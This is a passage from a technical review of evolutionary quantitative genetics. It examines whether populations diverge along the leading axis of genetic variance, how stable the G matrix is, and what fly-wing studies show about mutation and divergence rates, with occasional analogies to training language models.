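Species pairs also differed less overall when the angle between their direction of divergence and gmax was larger, and no pair had diverged far at a large angle. The collared flycatcher and the pied flycatcher are the clearest exception to the first result, because they separated fairly recently by genetic distance but differ in a direction very unlike gmax. They fit the second result, since they don't differ by much. They also interbreed, which may make their separation look more recent than it was.

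The evidence that the bias fades is weaker. Angles tended to be larger for pairs of species that separated longer ago, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The oldest pairs separated roughly four million years ago, and Schluter concluded that the bias lasts at least that long.

His chance value of 68 degrees suits some of these comparisons better than others. He generated random directions by breaking a stick of length 1 into five pieces and using the lengths as trait coefficients, which made every coefficient positive. He then measured each direction's angle to a single-trait axis, and wrote that any other fixed vector would give the same result. The other single-trait axes do, but an axis with equal positive coefficients on all five traits, which roughly represents general body size, gives an average below 40 degrees.

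If species could differ in any direction, the angle expected by chance would be about 68 degrees. But species that differ mainly in size will almost always differ in a direction fairly close to a size axis. In the Galápagos finches, gmax is close to an axis of general body size, so their small angles are weaker evidence than they seem that divergence follows gmax. This problem doesn't affect the sticklebacks, because Schluter corrected their measurements for size.

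### Measured variance in place of genetic variance

Genetic variances are hard to estimate, so Schluter also tried pmax, the direction in which the animals' measured traits vary most, whatever the cause of the variation. It lay 4.5 degrees from gmax in the finch, 16 in the stickleback, 18 in the mice, 26 in the flycatcher and 35 in the sparrow. Pmax predicted divergence almost as well as gmax did. Its average angle to the direction of divergence was 0.63 radians, compared with 0.61 for gmax, and the angle changed by no more than 11 degrees in any comparison. Schluter considered pmax good enough for coarse comparisons between species, but not for predicting the response to one generation of selection.

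Fossil studies have to use measured variance in place of genetic variance, because nobody can match a fossil shell with its parents. Holstad, Voje and colleagues (2024), in *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection*, tested this substitution on 669 traits of living species. On logarithmic scales, measured variance explained 81 per cent of the differences in genetic variance between traits, and the two rose almost in proportion. This shows only that traits with high measured variance tend to have high genetic variance. The leading directions of the two covariance matrices could still be as far apart as the sparrow's.

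Researchers who study language models can use only measured variance, and they can't assume that it will predict change as well as it does in animals. Measured variance is predictive in animals because part of it is genetic, and selection can act on that part. In Holstad and colleagues' data, about a third of the variance in morphological traits is genetic. The variance of a model's activations over a set of inputs may have no comparable link to what training can change.

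### Surveys of many species

Evolvability reflects genetic variance in every direction, whereas an angle to gmax depends only on where gmax points. For a unit vector v, evolvability is vᵀGv, the genetic variance along v. In the earlier two-trait example, it is 1.8 along gmax and averages 1 over all directions. To compare traits in different units, biologists usually divide each trait by its mean first, so that evolvability refers to proportional change.

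Opedal, Armbruster and colleagues (2022), in *Evolvability and trait function predict phenotypic divergence of plant populations*, applied this measure to 40 pairings of a G matrix with a matrix of differences among populations. They calculated evolvability along the direction from the population in which G was estimated to each of the other populations. Evolvability was above the average for that G matrix for 80.9 per cent of populations, and overall it was 1.62 times the average.

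Chance would produce a much lower share than 80.9 per cent, because a single dominant direction raises the average above the evolvability of most directions. With five traits, and the rest of the variance spread evenly, only about 37 per cent of random directions have above-average evolvability. The ratio of 1.62 is more modest, since evolvability along gmax is about 3.5 times the average if gmax holds 71 per cent of the variance in five traits, as in Schluter's sticklebacks. The plants had therefore diverged in directions with plenty of genetic variance, but often some way from gmax itself.

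Populations that had diverged further had usually done so in more evolvable directions, and none had diverged far in a direction of very low evolvability. The wildflower *Lobelia siphilitica* was a partial exception, because only its less diverged populations tended to lie in directions of high evolvability. The choice of traits can also hide a relationship. When Opedal and colleagues looked at the original *Lobelia* traits one at a time, those with more genetic variance had hardly diverged more than the others. The traits all partly reflected overall size and had similar evolvabilities, so there was little variation in evolvability to compare with divergence. When the researchers used eigenvectors to separate size from shape, the expected relationship between genetic variance and divergence appeared.

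Measuring divergence along eigenvectors can also introduce bias. On logarithmic scales, the slope of divergence on evolvability was 0.70 along the eigenvectors of G and 1.53 along those of the divergence matrix. Opedal and colleagues expected sampling error to produce such a gap. The leading eigenvector of an estimated matrix ranks first partly by chance, so the other matrix will tend to have less variance along it than a perfect match would imply. The same caution applies to picking a model's leading activation directions from one sample of text and looking for change along them.

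The relationship also appeared in a comparison of single traits across 26 species. A trait with 10 per cent more evolvability had diverged about 9.8 per cent more, measured as variance among population means. Divergence also depended on the trait's function. In a typical population, flower traits differed from the overall mean by about 7 per cent, and traits of leaves, stems and other vegetative parts by about 18 per cent. Evolvability and trait function together explained about 40 per cent of the variation in divergence.

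Holstad and colleagues extended the trait-by-trait comparison to animals and fossils:

| Comparison | Data | Extra divergence for 1% more evolvability | Variation in divergence explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living populations | 2,011 means for 280 traits in 33 species | 0.46% | 30% |
| Living species | 676 means for 130 traits in 96 species | 0.36% | 12% |
| Fossil series | 10,594 samples from 150 lineages | 0.42% | 37% |

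These slopes agree with the one for plants, although they look half as large. Holstad and colleagues measured divergence as a distance, which grows with the square root of a variance, so their slopes need doubling before comparing them with the plant slope.

The table also provides evidence of fading, which Schluter lacked. Evolvability explained less than half as much of the divergence among species as among populations. Traits with high evolvability diverged about equally at both levels, whereas traits with low evolvability diverged more among species than among populations. We would expect this pattern if change along low-variance directions is slow but eventually catches up. In the fossils, the variance within one sample also predicted the size of the change to the next, though it explained only 17 per cent of the variation in those changes.

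### Eucalypts and pupfish

The closest match with gmax comes from the Tasmanian blue gum, *Eucalyptus globulus*. *Population Divergence along a Genetic Line of Least Resistance* (Costa e Silva, Potts and Harrison, 2020) examines four traits in 1,857 trees from ten populations in mainland Australia and the islands to its south. The trees all grew in one trial in northern Tasmania, so differences in soil and climate between their home regions could not directly affect the results. The traits were wood density, lignin content (lignin stiffens cell walls), lignin composition, and the content of extractives, which are soluble compounds that protect the wood from decay.

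Costa e Silva and colleagues estimated the ancestral value of each trait from the populations' family tree and measured each population's direction of change from those values. These directions were on average 20.3 degrees from gmax, compared with 63.5 degrees expected by chance with four traits. The main axis of divergence among the populations was only 5.9 degrees from gmax. Evolvability in the directions of divergence was almost three times the average, and the maximum possible was about 3.4 times the average because gmax held 84 per cent of the variance.

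Scaling probably contributed to these numbers. Extractives, which had the highest evolvability of the four traits, make up only about 5 per cent of the wood's dry weight, so a small absolute difference is a large proportional one. If the researchers had divided each trait by its standard deviation instead of its mean, gmax could have pointed in a different direction.

*Adaptive radiation along ecological and morphological lines of least resistance* (2025) examines behaviour as well as anatomy in two groups of pupfish, small Caribbean fish. In each group, specialists evolved independently from a generalist. The specialists include fish that eat bivalves, plankton or the scales of other fish. Within generalist populations, the main axes of variation in head shape and diet matched the main axes of difference between species almost everywhere. Nearly all the generalist populations also ate small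 amounts of the foods that the specialists depend on, so even an extreme diet such as scales had some precedent.

The pupfish researchers measured phenotypic rather than genetic variation, and they measured it in living generalists rather than in the specialists' ancestors. The specialists on San Salvador Island in the Bahamas are less than 10,000 years old and share lakes with the generalists, and *Hybridization alters the shape of the genotypic fitness landscape* describes persistent interbreeding between them. Some of the variation in today's generalists may therefore have come from the specialists, in which case the divergence itself would have partly produced the match.

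### Divergence that did not follow gmax

Rainbow fish are the most informative counterexample, because the same adaptation evolved more than once. Two Australian species that are not each other's closest relatives have both colonised lakes from streams. In both, lake fish have longer heads and shorter fins along the midline than stream fish, and they keep this shape when raised in a laboratory. *Phenotypic Divergence along Lines of Genetic Variance* (McGuigan, Chenoweth and Blows, 2005) measured 21 distances between points on the body in eight populations and estimated G from 44 families of one species.

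With all the differences pooled, the main axis of divergence lay 12.9 degrees from gmax, an even closer match than in the sticklebacks. But both directions described overall body size, which has no known role in the adaptation to lakes. McGuigan and colleagues therefore separated the divergence shared by lake fish of both species from the differences between species and the differences between populations of one species in the same habitat. The differences between species, and between populations in the same habitat, lay mostly along the leading eigenvectors of G, which is also expected under genetic drift. The adaptation to lakes was only weakly related to gmax and involved eigenvectors with much less genetic variance.

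The lakes are up to a million years old and the fish breed once or twice a year, so lake populations have had as many as two million generations to reach their optimum. The result therefore fits the prediction that the bias eventually disappears. It also means we can't infer from a small overall angle that adaptation followed gmax, and none of Schluter's comparisons separated adaptation from other change in this way.

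How strongly the rainbow fish count against the hypothesis depends on the measure. The coefficients that McGuigan and colleagues published imply an angle of about 68 degrees between the lake adaptation and gmax. With 21 traits, chance would give about 80 degrees, so the overlap is weak. But they estimated that gmax holds 96 per cent of the genetic variance, or perhaps as little as 78 per cent, and with either figure even this weak overlap gives the adaptation at least twice the average evolvability. By the measure that Opedal and colleagues used, the adaptation would count as a supporting case.

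Sticklebacks have also produced a counterexample. *Foraging trait (co)variances in stickleback evolve deterministically* (Berner, Stutz and Bolnick, 2010) compared 18 lake populations with the marine ancestor and concluded that trait variances and covariances did not predict how the fish had diversified. It used the variances of the measured traits rather than their genetic variances. The covariance matrices differed strikingly between populations, mainly because the variance of gill raker length had changed. This matters for Schluter's result because his G matrix came from a lake form that had already diverged from the marine fish. If the lake environment changed that form's trait variances as well as its averages, the angle of 18 degrees may be weak evidence about the ancestor's gmax. Biologists also count *Population divergence and morphometric integration in the greenfinch* (1999) among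 the cases against, and its subtitle raises the possibility that the birds evolved "against the trajectory of least resistance".

### Limits of the comparative design

Schluter's 23 comparisons provide far fewer than 23 independent pieces of evidence. All nine sparrow comparisons start from the song sparrow, and several of its relatives share part of their evolutionary history. He gave less weight to species whose branches on the family tree overlapped, but this doesn't correct for errors in the song sparrow's gmax, which would change all nine angles at once. Researchers face the same problem when they compare many language models post-trained from one base model.

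Few of these studies measured selection, which may have favoured the direction of gmax anyway. Costa e Silva and colleagues can't rule this out for their trees, since selection for resistance to wood decay may have favoured the same combination of traits within and between populations. Gene flow can also produce a match between gmax and the direction of divergence by carrying the differences between populations into each of them.

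Drift is easier to test when the age of the populations is known. Most of the plant populations were of unknown age, so Opedal and colleagues used the geographic distance between populations as a rough substitute. They still doubted that drift explained their results. On average, divergence was about equal to evolvability. Drift would produce that much divergence in about as many generations as the effective population size, which they considered too short a time for species that often live in small populations.

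Chenoweth and colleagues avoided several of these problems when they tried their proposed test on nine populations of the fly *Drosophila serrata*. Females choose mates partly by the waxy compounds on the male's body, so the researchers used female preferences as their measure of selection. Preferences alone predicted the differences among males poorly, but adding each population's G matrix improved the prediction significantly. This is better evidence of genetic constraint than a small angle to gmax, although the researchers did not measure natural selection on the same compounds.

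Most of the other comparisons used one G matrix for a whole group. A biologist who applies the song sparrow's G to the sparrows' common ancestor assumes that G hardly changed while the species diverged. Testing that assumption requires G matrices from several related species, which biologists have since estimated for *Anolis* lizards, among others.

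## Whether the genetic covariance matrix stays constant

Lande's equation predicts one generation of change, so predicting change over thousands of generations means adding up thousands of responses, each calculated with that generation's G. Suppose selection favours only trait 1, with β = (1, 0), for two generations. If both traits keep a genetic variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, the population moves by (2, 1.6). If the covariance changes to −0.8 after the first generation, the responses are (1, 0.8) and (1, −0.8), and trait 2 ends up where it started. A biologist who measured G only at the end would wrongly conclude that trait 2 had fallen by 1.6. If every entry of G instead doubles after the first generation, the total is (3, 2.4), a larger change in the same direction.

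The claim that species diverge along gmax therefore requires only that gmax keep its direction and keep much more variance than the other axes, even if the rest of G changes. Inferring past selection from the difference between two species requires G to be more stable, because the calculation uses the inverse of G, in which the smallest and least certain variances matter most.

### Forces that change G

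Arnold, Bürger and colleagues (2008), in *Understanding the Evolution and Stability of the G-Matrix*, picture G for two traits as an ellipse. Its size is the total genetic variance, its shape depends on how the axes share that variance, and its orientation is the direction of the axes. Stabilising selection, which favours animals close to an optimum, removes variance every generation, mostly in the directions where fitness falls fastest. Drift also removes variance. Averaged over many populations, it shrinks the ellipse evenly, but a single small population loses some gene variants and keeps others by chance, so its ellipse can turn or narrow. Mutation replaces the lost variance, and mutations that affect both traits at once add it in a particular direction. Migrants from a population with different trait means stretch the ellipse along the line between the two means, which can either lengthen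 its long axis, gmax, or rotate it.

Nobody had derived equations for how these forces balance in a finite population, so the review relies on simulations. The simulations typically follow two traits, 10 to 100 genes, and hundreds to thousands of individuals over thousands of generations. The table shows the results of five runs with a fixed optimum and an effective population size of 342.

| Correlation between a mutation's effects on the two traits | Correlation favoured by selection | Average genetic correlation |
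|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

G settled into a shape between those favored by mutation and selection. When both correlations were zero, the average ellipse was nearly a circle and its axes rotated a lot, because a small random change is enough to give a circle a long axis. The orientation hardly changed when both correlations were 0.9. It was also more stable in larger populations.

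In other simulations with a moving optimum, G kept its orientation best when the optimum moved along the direction in which fitness falls off most slowly, and less well when it moved across that direction. If one trait's optimum kept moving while the other's stayed fixed, the second trait could remain permanently away from its optimum. In the earlier two-trait example, by contrast, trait 2 returned to its optimum once selection on trait 1 had weakened. The pattern of mutation can also slowly evolve to match the fitness landscape, which makes G even more stable.

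Arnold and colleagues also counted results from 31 studies that had compared the eigenvectors of G matrices from real organisms. The matrices shared at least one eigenvector in 78 per cent of comparisons between species, 74 per cent between populations of one species, 75 per cent between the sexes and 78 per cent between experimental treatments. They take this as a sign that large populations and persistent selection are common in nature. But a single shared eigenvector was enough to count, and it need not have been gmax. It's odd, too, that separate species matched as often as males and females of one population. Either G barely changes as species separate, or many of the studies were too small to detect a change.

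The genetic covariance matrix can change while trait means stay the same. Mallard, Noble and colleagues (2023), in *Phenotypic stasis with genetic divergence*, kept nematode worms in an unchanging laboratory environment for 240 generations and recorded how often the worms switched between moving forwards, moving backwards and resting. The average switching rates did not diverge from those of the ancestral population, but the genetic covariance matrix did, and during the last 100 generations it came to differ between three replicate populations. The researchers attribute the changes in the matrix to drift and the stable averages to stabilising selection.

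### Comparing two matrices

Biologists use several tests to compare G matrices, and the tests can disagree. In each of the four populations below, three traits have no genetic covariance with one another, so each trait is an eigenvector of G. The last three columns compare each population with population A.

| Population | Genetic variances | Angle between gmax vectors | Krzanowski's index (maximum 2) | Angle between responses to β = (1, 1, 1) |
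|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 1 | – | – | – |
| B | 4, 5, 1 | 90° | 2 | 13° |
| C | 9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0° | 2 | 34° |
| D | 10, 8, 2 | 0° | 2 | 0° |

The angle between two gmax vectors depends on which axis ranks first in each population. Populations A and B have the same top two axes, with similar variances but in opposite order, so their gmax vectors are 90 degrees apart even though the populations would evolve in much the same way. C has the same gmax as A but would respond quite differently to selection on all three traits.

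The random skewers method measures that difference in response. The researcher draws a random selection gradient, multiplies it by each matrix and takes the cosine of the angle between the two responses, then averages the cosines over many gradients. For the gradient (1, 1, 1), A responds with (5, 4, 1) and B with (4, 5, 1), which gives a cosine of 41/42. No gradient puts the two responses more than 13 degrees apart. Because the method compares only directions, it finds no difference between A and D, even though a population with D would evolve twice as fast.

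An average over all selection gradients can also hide a big change in the response to one of them. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* reports a breeding experiment on *Brassica rapa*, the species that includes turnips. The genetic variance of height was about 23 cm² in the control line and 2.8 cm² in the line selected for tallness, where gmax also turned away from height. The random skewers correlation was still above 0.70 for every pair of lines. This correlation is a cosine, and a cosine of 0.70 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so two matrices can differ substantially even when the test reports a strong correlation.

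Krzanowski's method checks whether the leading eigenvectors of two matrices span the same subspace. With two eigenvectors from each matrix, the researcher squares the cosine of the angle between each of the four pairs and adds the results. The total is 2 for every population in the table, because the two leading eigenvectors always span traits 1 and 2. Melo, Garcia and colleagues (2016) note in *EvolQG*, a software package for such comparisons, that the method ignores how much variance each direction has. They include a variant that weights each squared cosine by the corresponding variances.

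Costa e Silva and colleagues applied both tests to their blue gums before treating the trees as one group. The responses of the mainland and island populations were 17 degrees apart on average. The populations scored 1.78 out of 2 on the index, compared with an average of 1 for two unrelated planes in a space of four traits.

*Characterizing the evolution of genetic variance using genetic covariance tensors* (Hine, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2009) introduced a method for finding how a set of matrices differs. The method lists the distinct entries of each G (six numbers for three traits, 36 for eight) and multiplies the covariances by √2 because each occurs twice in the matrix. The covariance matrix of these lists across populations represents the genetic covariance tensor. Its leading eigenvector, folded back into a square table called an eigentensor, is the pattern of change in G that accounts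 for the largest share of the differences. The eigentensor's own eigenvectors are the trait combinations that gained or lost variance. Between A and D the pattern is proportional to (5, 4, 1), which is growth of the entire matrix. Between A and B it is (−1, 1, 0), a transfer of variance from trait 1 to trait 2.

Aguirre, Hine and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing G*, tried several of these methods on six fly populations and judged the tensor the most widely applicable, because it captures all the variation among the matrices. However, it measures absolute changes. If the variance of trait 3 fell from 1 to 0.1, the population would respond ten times more slowly to selection on that trait, yet the tensor would give this less weight than a rise in the variance of trait 1 from 5 to 6. The version in Melo and colleagues' package first takes logarithms relative to an average matrix, so that equal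 proportional changes count equally. Melo and colleagues also warn that the method needs many populations and many individuals in each.

### Sampling error in G

Even two estimates from the same population will differ, and gmax is hardest to estimate when the largest variances are close together. Suppose we could observe the genetic values of 50 animals directly. The estimated gmax would typically be off by about 3 degrees if the variances along two axes were 1.8 and 0.2, and by about 20 degrees if they were 1.2 and 0.8. In practice, biologists infer genetic values from relatives, so the errors are larger.

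Melo and colleagues describe a correction based on repeatability, which is how well repeated estimates of the same matrix agree. If the repeatability is 0.8 for both matrices, an observed correlation of 0.72 between them becomes 0.72/0.8, or 0.9. The repeatability estimate has to account for the family structure of the data, because methods designed for measured traits severely underestimate the error in G.

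A common significance test had a similar flaw. To estimate how much the matrices would differ if all the populations shared one G, it simulates animals' genetic values from the estimated matrices, shuffles them between populations and recomputes the matrices. According to *A note on simulating null distributions for G matrix comparisons* (2019), this leaves out the uncertainty in estimating genetic values, which researchers can't measure directly. The simulated differences are therefore far too small, and sampling error can be mistaken for evolution of G.

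Sampling error can also hide real differences. The confidence interval for the blue gums' index ran from 1.32 to 1.94, which includes both a near-perfect match and a fairly poor one. *Introduced populations of ragweed show as much evolutionary potential as native populations* found no significant divergence among the leading subspaces of six populations, but the subspaces may still have differed.

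### Seven species of *Anolis*

*Adaptive radiation along a deeply conserved genetic line of least resistance* (McGlothlin, Kobiela and colleagues, 2018) estimated G separately for seven species of Caribbean *Anolis* lizards. Anoles have independently evolved similar habitat specialists on each large island. The study included long-limbed species that live low on tree trunks, shorter-limbed species that live near the treetops, and one narrow-bodied species that lives in grass and bushes. They came from Puerto Rico, Jamaica and the Bahamian island of South Bimini, and their lineages separated roughly 20 to 40 million years ago. After so much time and adaptation, McGlothlin and colleagues had reason to expect little overlap between divergence and gmax.

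They bred wild-caught lizards in the laboratory, X-rayed 2,904 young from 512 mothers at up to four ages, and measured eight skeletal traits: jaw length, the widths of the head, chest and pelvis, and the lengths of four limb bones. They corrected all eight for body length. They then applied Krzanowski's method to the four leading eigenvectors of each species' G and obtained a set of axes that the species shared.

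The main shared axis, which mostly represents limb length, scored 6.94 out of a possible 7. A high score is partly expected, because four eigenvectors span half of an eight-trait space, so even a random direction would score 3.5, and the method searches for the direction that scores highest. The axis's share of the genetic variance is stronger evidence. It held between 46 and 61 per cent in every species, whereas an even spread would give it 12.5 per cent.

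| Directions compared | Angle |
|---|---|
| gmax of one species and gmax of another | 11.8° to 46.7° |
| gmax of each species and the main axis of divergence | 23° to 37° |
| Main shared axis and the main axis of divergence | 21.0° |
| Main shared axis and the second axis of divergence | 88.6° |
| Second shared axis and the second axis of divergence | 41.0° |
| Main axis of change in G and the main shared axis | 30.4° |
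| Main axis of change in G and the main axis of divergence | 32.1° |

The main axis of divergence accounted for 73.5 per cent of the differences between species' averages. It runs from short-limbed, narrow-headed species to long-limbed, wide-headed ones. In simulations with random directions, only 5 per cent of angles were below 47.6 degrees and 0.1 per cent below 24 degrees, so by that standard an angle of 21 degrees is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

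However, this comparison has the same problem as Schluter's finch comparisons. Every coefficient of both axes is positive, and random directions with only positive coefficients would typically be about 40 degrees apart. On that stricter comparison, 21 degrees is still a close match, but some of the angles for individual species are not unusually small.

The second axis of divergence accounted for 18.5 per cent of the differences and was nearly perpendicular to the main shared axis. It runs from wide bodies with short hindlimbs to narrow bodies with long hindlimbs, and it separates all three habitat types. As in the rainbow fish, part of a well-understood adaptation did not follow gmax.

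G itself had changed. Total genetic variance differed more between species than the shape or orientation of G did. The leading eigentensor accounted for 48 per cent of the divergence in G and correlated closely with total genetic variance (r = 0.95). Within that eigentensor, a single trait combination, again limb length, accounted for 41 per cent of all the divergence in G and lay about 30 degrees from the main shared axis (see table). The matrices had mostly grown or shrunk along an axis they already shared, which left the bias towards that axis intact.

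Another analysis led to the same conclusion. On logarithmic scales, the differences between species in genetic variance along an axis rose with the variance itself at a slope of 1.83. The slope would be 2 if variance changed by the same percentage along every axis. But sampling error produces nearly the same pattern, because the error in an estimated variance is roughly proportional to the variance. That error could be large here, since one of the seven matrices, with 36 distinct entries, was estimated from only 144 young of 35 mothers. Some of the change is probably real, because the two species from the small island of South Bimini had less total genetic variance than those from the larger islands, as expected from genetic drift.

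Sampling error is a weaker objection to the persistence of the main axis, because independent errors would tend to make the species' gmax vectors less alike. The overlap has lasted five to ten times as long as it had in the oldest pairs Schluter compared. McGlothlin and colleagues couldn't tell whether genetic constraint had directed the lizards' evolution or selection had shaped both the species and their G matrices, though they found selection more plausible.

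### Ecotypes of an Australian wildflower

*Evolution of Genetic Variance during Adaptive Radiation* (2018) examined a much younger case, four forms of an Australian plant, *Senecio*, that grow in contrasting environments and differ in their architecture and leaves. Their genetic variance had also diverged, both in individual traits and in how it was distributed across combinations of traits. A G matrix estimated from one form may therefore describe another poorly, even though the forms began to diverge less than a million years ago.

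The changes in G overlapped with the changes in the trait averages, and much of the divergence involved trait combinations with substantial genetic variance. The researchers suggest that selection had created some of that variance. A gene variant with frequency p and effect a contributes 2p(1 − p)a² to the additive genetic variance. If selection in a new environment raises a rare variant from a frequency of 1 per cent to 50 per cent, its contribution grows about 25-fold, and the population gains variance in the direction it is already moving. Above 50 per cent the contribution falls, so the gain is temporary unless other variants replace the lost variance.

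McGlothlin and colleagues consider the wildflower result similar to theirs, because in both groups G changed along the directions in which the averages diverged. But the two studies have different implications for prediction. In the lizards, the main axis was shared by species that had been separated for tens of millions of years, so a G matrix from one species gives a fair idea of how the others differ. If selection added variance in the wildflowers as they adapted, a G matrix measured afterwards would make their divergence look more predictable than it was.

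### What "constant" can mean

In the strictest sense, G is constant if the whole matrix stays the same. One estimate then predicts both the speed and the direction of the response to any selection gradient. Neither the lizards' matrices nor the wildflowers' were constant in this sense. If only the size of the matrix changes, as between A and D in the example, the estimate still predicts the direction of the response but not its speed.

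A weaker claim is that the leading axis stays the same. This was roughly true of the lizards, and it is enough to predict a bias towards gmax if gmax keeps a large share of the variance. It isn't enough to predict the response to a particular gradient, as A and C show.

The weakest claim is that most of the variance stays along the same few axes, though their order by variance may change. A and B share such a subspace even though their gmax vectors are perpendicular. If only this claim holds, a biologist could say which directions will probably remain difficult for evolution, but not which of the easy ones a population will take. The distinction also matters for pretrained networks, because training could rotate individual singular vectors within a subspace that stays fixed.

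## Why divergence and genetic variance coincide: fly wings and laboratory populations

A stable G matrix makes prediction possible, but it doesn't explain why species diverge along gmax. Biologists have proposed four main explanations. All four are consistent with a small angle between divergence and gmax, but they predict different rates of evolution, so measuring the rate can help distinguish them.

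### Four explanations and the rates they predict

The phrase "line of least resistance" suggests that variation is scarce. A population can evolve only in directions where it has variants to select from, so it evolves furthest where mutation supplies the most variation. If so, divergence should be close to the limit set by that supply, and lineages should change faster when they evolve along high-variance directions.

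Alternatively, past selection may have shaped both G and divergence. If selection repeatedly favoured the same trait combinations, it would have moved species along them while also preserving or creating variation in them. McGlothlin and colleagues leaned towards this explanation for their lizards. Divergence can then be slow, because selection determines its rate, but selection has to favour the same combinations for a very long time.

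Drift gives the most exact prediction. When drift and mutation are in balance, G equals 2NₑV_M, where V_M is the variance that new mutations add per generation. Drift adds G/Nₑ to divergence each generation, so the population size Nₑ cancels and the rate is 2V_M.

Finally, selection on one trait can change others, or keep them from changing, through pleiotropy, meaning that one gene affects several traits. For example, the mice get heavier under selection for longer tibias. To see how pleiotropy can limit change, suppose a mutation moves a vein in a fly's wing and also makes males less fertile. Selection removes the mutation even if the position of the vein makes no difference to the fly. Flies with unusual wings will then leave fewer offspring on average, because they carry more such mutations, and a biologist who measures only wings will see what is called apparent stabilising selection.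 A trait under such selection can diverge far more slowly than it would under drift alone.

### Fly wings across 185 million years

Fly wings are a good test case because a computer can precisely locate the points where their veins cross. Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017), in *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, located 12 such points on more than 50,000 wings of fruit flies and their relatives. They estimated M, the matrix of variances and covariances that mutation adds per generation, from inbred laboratory flies in which new mutations had arisen. They used one Florida population of *Drosophila melanogaster* to estimate G, and 117 species and subspecies to estimate the rate of divergence. The rate of divergence in wing shape rose with mutational variance at a slope of 1.02 on logarithmic scales, so a direction with twice the mutational variance had diverged about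 twice as fast. Mutational variance explained 92 per cent of the variation in divergence rate between directions.

Rohner and Berger (2023), in *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution*, found a similar pattern without measuring mutation. As in the study of dung beetle legs, they measured random variation in development by comparing left and right, here the wings of the black scavenger fly *Sepsis punctum*. The two wings differed most in the directions in which related species had diverged most. These left-right differences also predicted mutational variance in *D. melanogaster* (slope 0.78, 76 per cent of variation explained), although the two lineages separated about 64 million years ago.

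The match was weaker for recent adaptation. Populations of *S. punctum* from different latitudes differ in wing shape, probably because of climate, and the direction of that difference accounted for 14 per cent of the developmental variance, compared with 5 per cent for a random direction. If development limits how wing shape can evolve, we would expect the match to be closest over short periods.

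*Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* (Rohner and Berger, 2025) then extended the comparison to more than 900 species in 43 fly families, many of them measured from published drawings. Mutation in *D. melanogaster* and asymmetry in *S. punctum* both predicted divergence over 185 million years, though with slopes well below 1.

The slope of 1.02 is disputed. Houle and colleagues compared two matrices by measuring the variance of each along the eigenvectors of their average. Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Fly wing evolution explained by a neutral model with mutational pleiotropy*, showed that this procedure pushes the slope towards 1. Suppose mutation has variances of 9 and 1 along the horizontal and vertical axes, while divergence has variances of 9 and 1 along the two diagonals. Divergence then has a variance of 5 along both mutational axes, so the true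 slope is 0. But the leading axis of the averaged matrix lies halfway between the horizontal and a diagonal. Both matrices have a variance of 7.8 along it and 2.2 along the other axis, which gives a slope of 1.

When Jiang and Zhang used the eigenvectors of M alone, the slope fell to 0.54. Houle and two of his co-authors still described the relationship as nearly proportional in a preprint later that year. Rohner and Berger avoided the problem by taking their axes from a third matrix, estimated independently in another species.

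| Study | Predictor | Divergence among | Slope | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houle and colleagues | Mutational variance | Drosophilids, 40 million years | 1.02 | 92% |
| Houle and colleagues | Genetic variance | Drosophilids, 40 million years | 1.18 | 91% |
| Jiang and Zhang | Mutational variance | Drosophilids, 40 million years | 0.54 | – |
| Jiang and Zhang | Genetic variance | Drosophilids, 40 million years | 0.95 | – |
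| Rohner and Berger, 2023 | Left–right differences | 36 sepsid species and subspecies | 1.27 | 77% |
| Rohner and Berger, 2023 | Left–right differences in a sepsid | Drosophilids, 40 million years | 0.60 | 38% |
| Rohner and Berger, 2025 | Mutational variance | 43 fly families, 185 million years | 0.66 | 79% |
| Rohner and Berger, 2025 | Left–right differences | 43 fly families, 185 million years | 0.61 | 76% |

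Whichever slope is right, wings have diverged most in the directions where mutation and development produce the most variation.

### The rate paradox

Wings have also diverged very slowly. Houle and colleagues calculated that a million years of evolution has produced only as much variance among species as mutation would produce in 187 generations. A million years is ten million generations at ten a year, so drift should have produced more than 10,000 times the observed divergence. Rohner and Berger found a shortfall of about the same size across the fly families, even though they assumed only one generation a year.

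Fly wings also evolve much more slowly than they could. Breeders selecting on wing shape in the laboratory change it by several genetic standard deviations in tens of generations, while the average change over a million years of evolution is about 0.7. A shortage of variation therefore can't explain why fly wings have diverged so little, and drift alone can't explain their divergence. The same comparison is worth making for language models. If training changes a model much less than it could have, overlap with high-variance directions doesn't mean that training couldn't have changed the model in other directions.

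Houle and colleagues compared their results with nine models of evolution, of which the table shows seven.

| Model | Rate of divergence | Slope on mutational variance | Resemblance between related species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | High | 1 | High |
| Directional selection that fluctuates | High | 2 | High |
| A different direction of selection in each lineage | Very high | 2 | Intermediate |
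| Optimum wanders slowly, without limit | Low | About 0 | High |
| Optimum wanders slowly around a fixed point | Low | About 0 | Intermediate |
| Optimum wanders at medium speed around a fixed point | Low | 0 to 1 | Low |
| Optimum jumps at random | Low | 0 | None |
| Fly wings | Low | About 1 | High |

Directional selection gives a slope of 2 because the variance of the responses grows with the square of the genetic variance, as in the formula GBG. If an optimum moves slowly, populations keep up with it however much variance they have, so the slope is close to 0. No model matches the flies in all three columns, even if the slope of 1 is replaced with Jiang and Zhang's 0.54.

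Holstad and colleagues explained their results by optima that shift rapidly within fixed bounds. Populations with more genetic variance follow the shifts more closely, so they differ more at any given moment, while long-term divergence stays low. Rohner and Berger doubt that this explanation applies to wings, because such shifts would erase the resemblance between relatives, yet ancestry accounts for 86 per cent of the variance among families in their data.

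Usable variation could still be scarce if nearly all mutations affecting wings do harm elsewhere in the body. Houle and colleagues considered this possible but implausible, because the harmful share would have to be similar in every direction. Jiang and Zhang dropped that requirement. In their simulations, wing traits don't affect fitness, but mutations also affect other traits that do, and selection removes any mutation that lowers fitness by more than one part in two million. Traits with more mutational variance are linked to more of these other traits, so they lose a larger share of their mutations. The model produces slow divergence, a slope below 1 and a strong resemblance between relatives, as in the flies.

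If harmful side effects are this common, flies with unusual wings should be less fit. Rohner and Berger tested this in 71 family lines of *S. punctum* and found no relationship between wing shape and survival, development rate, lifespan, body size or early reproduction, though they acknowledge they could have missed a subtle one. They also found that lineages moving along high-variance directions had not evolved faster than others, which counts against any simple form of the scarcity explanation.

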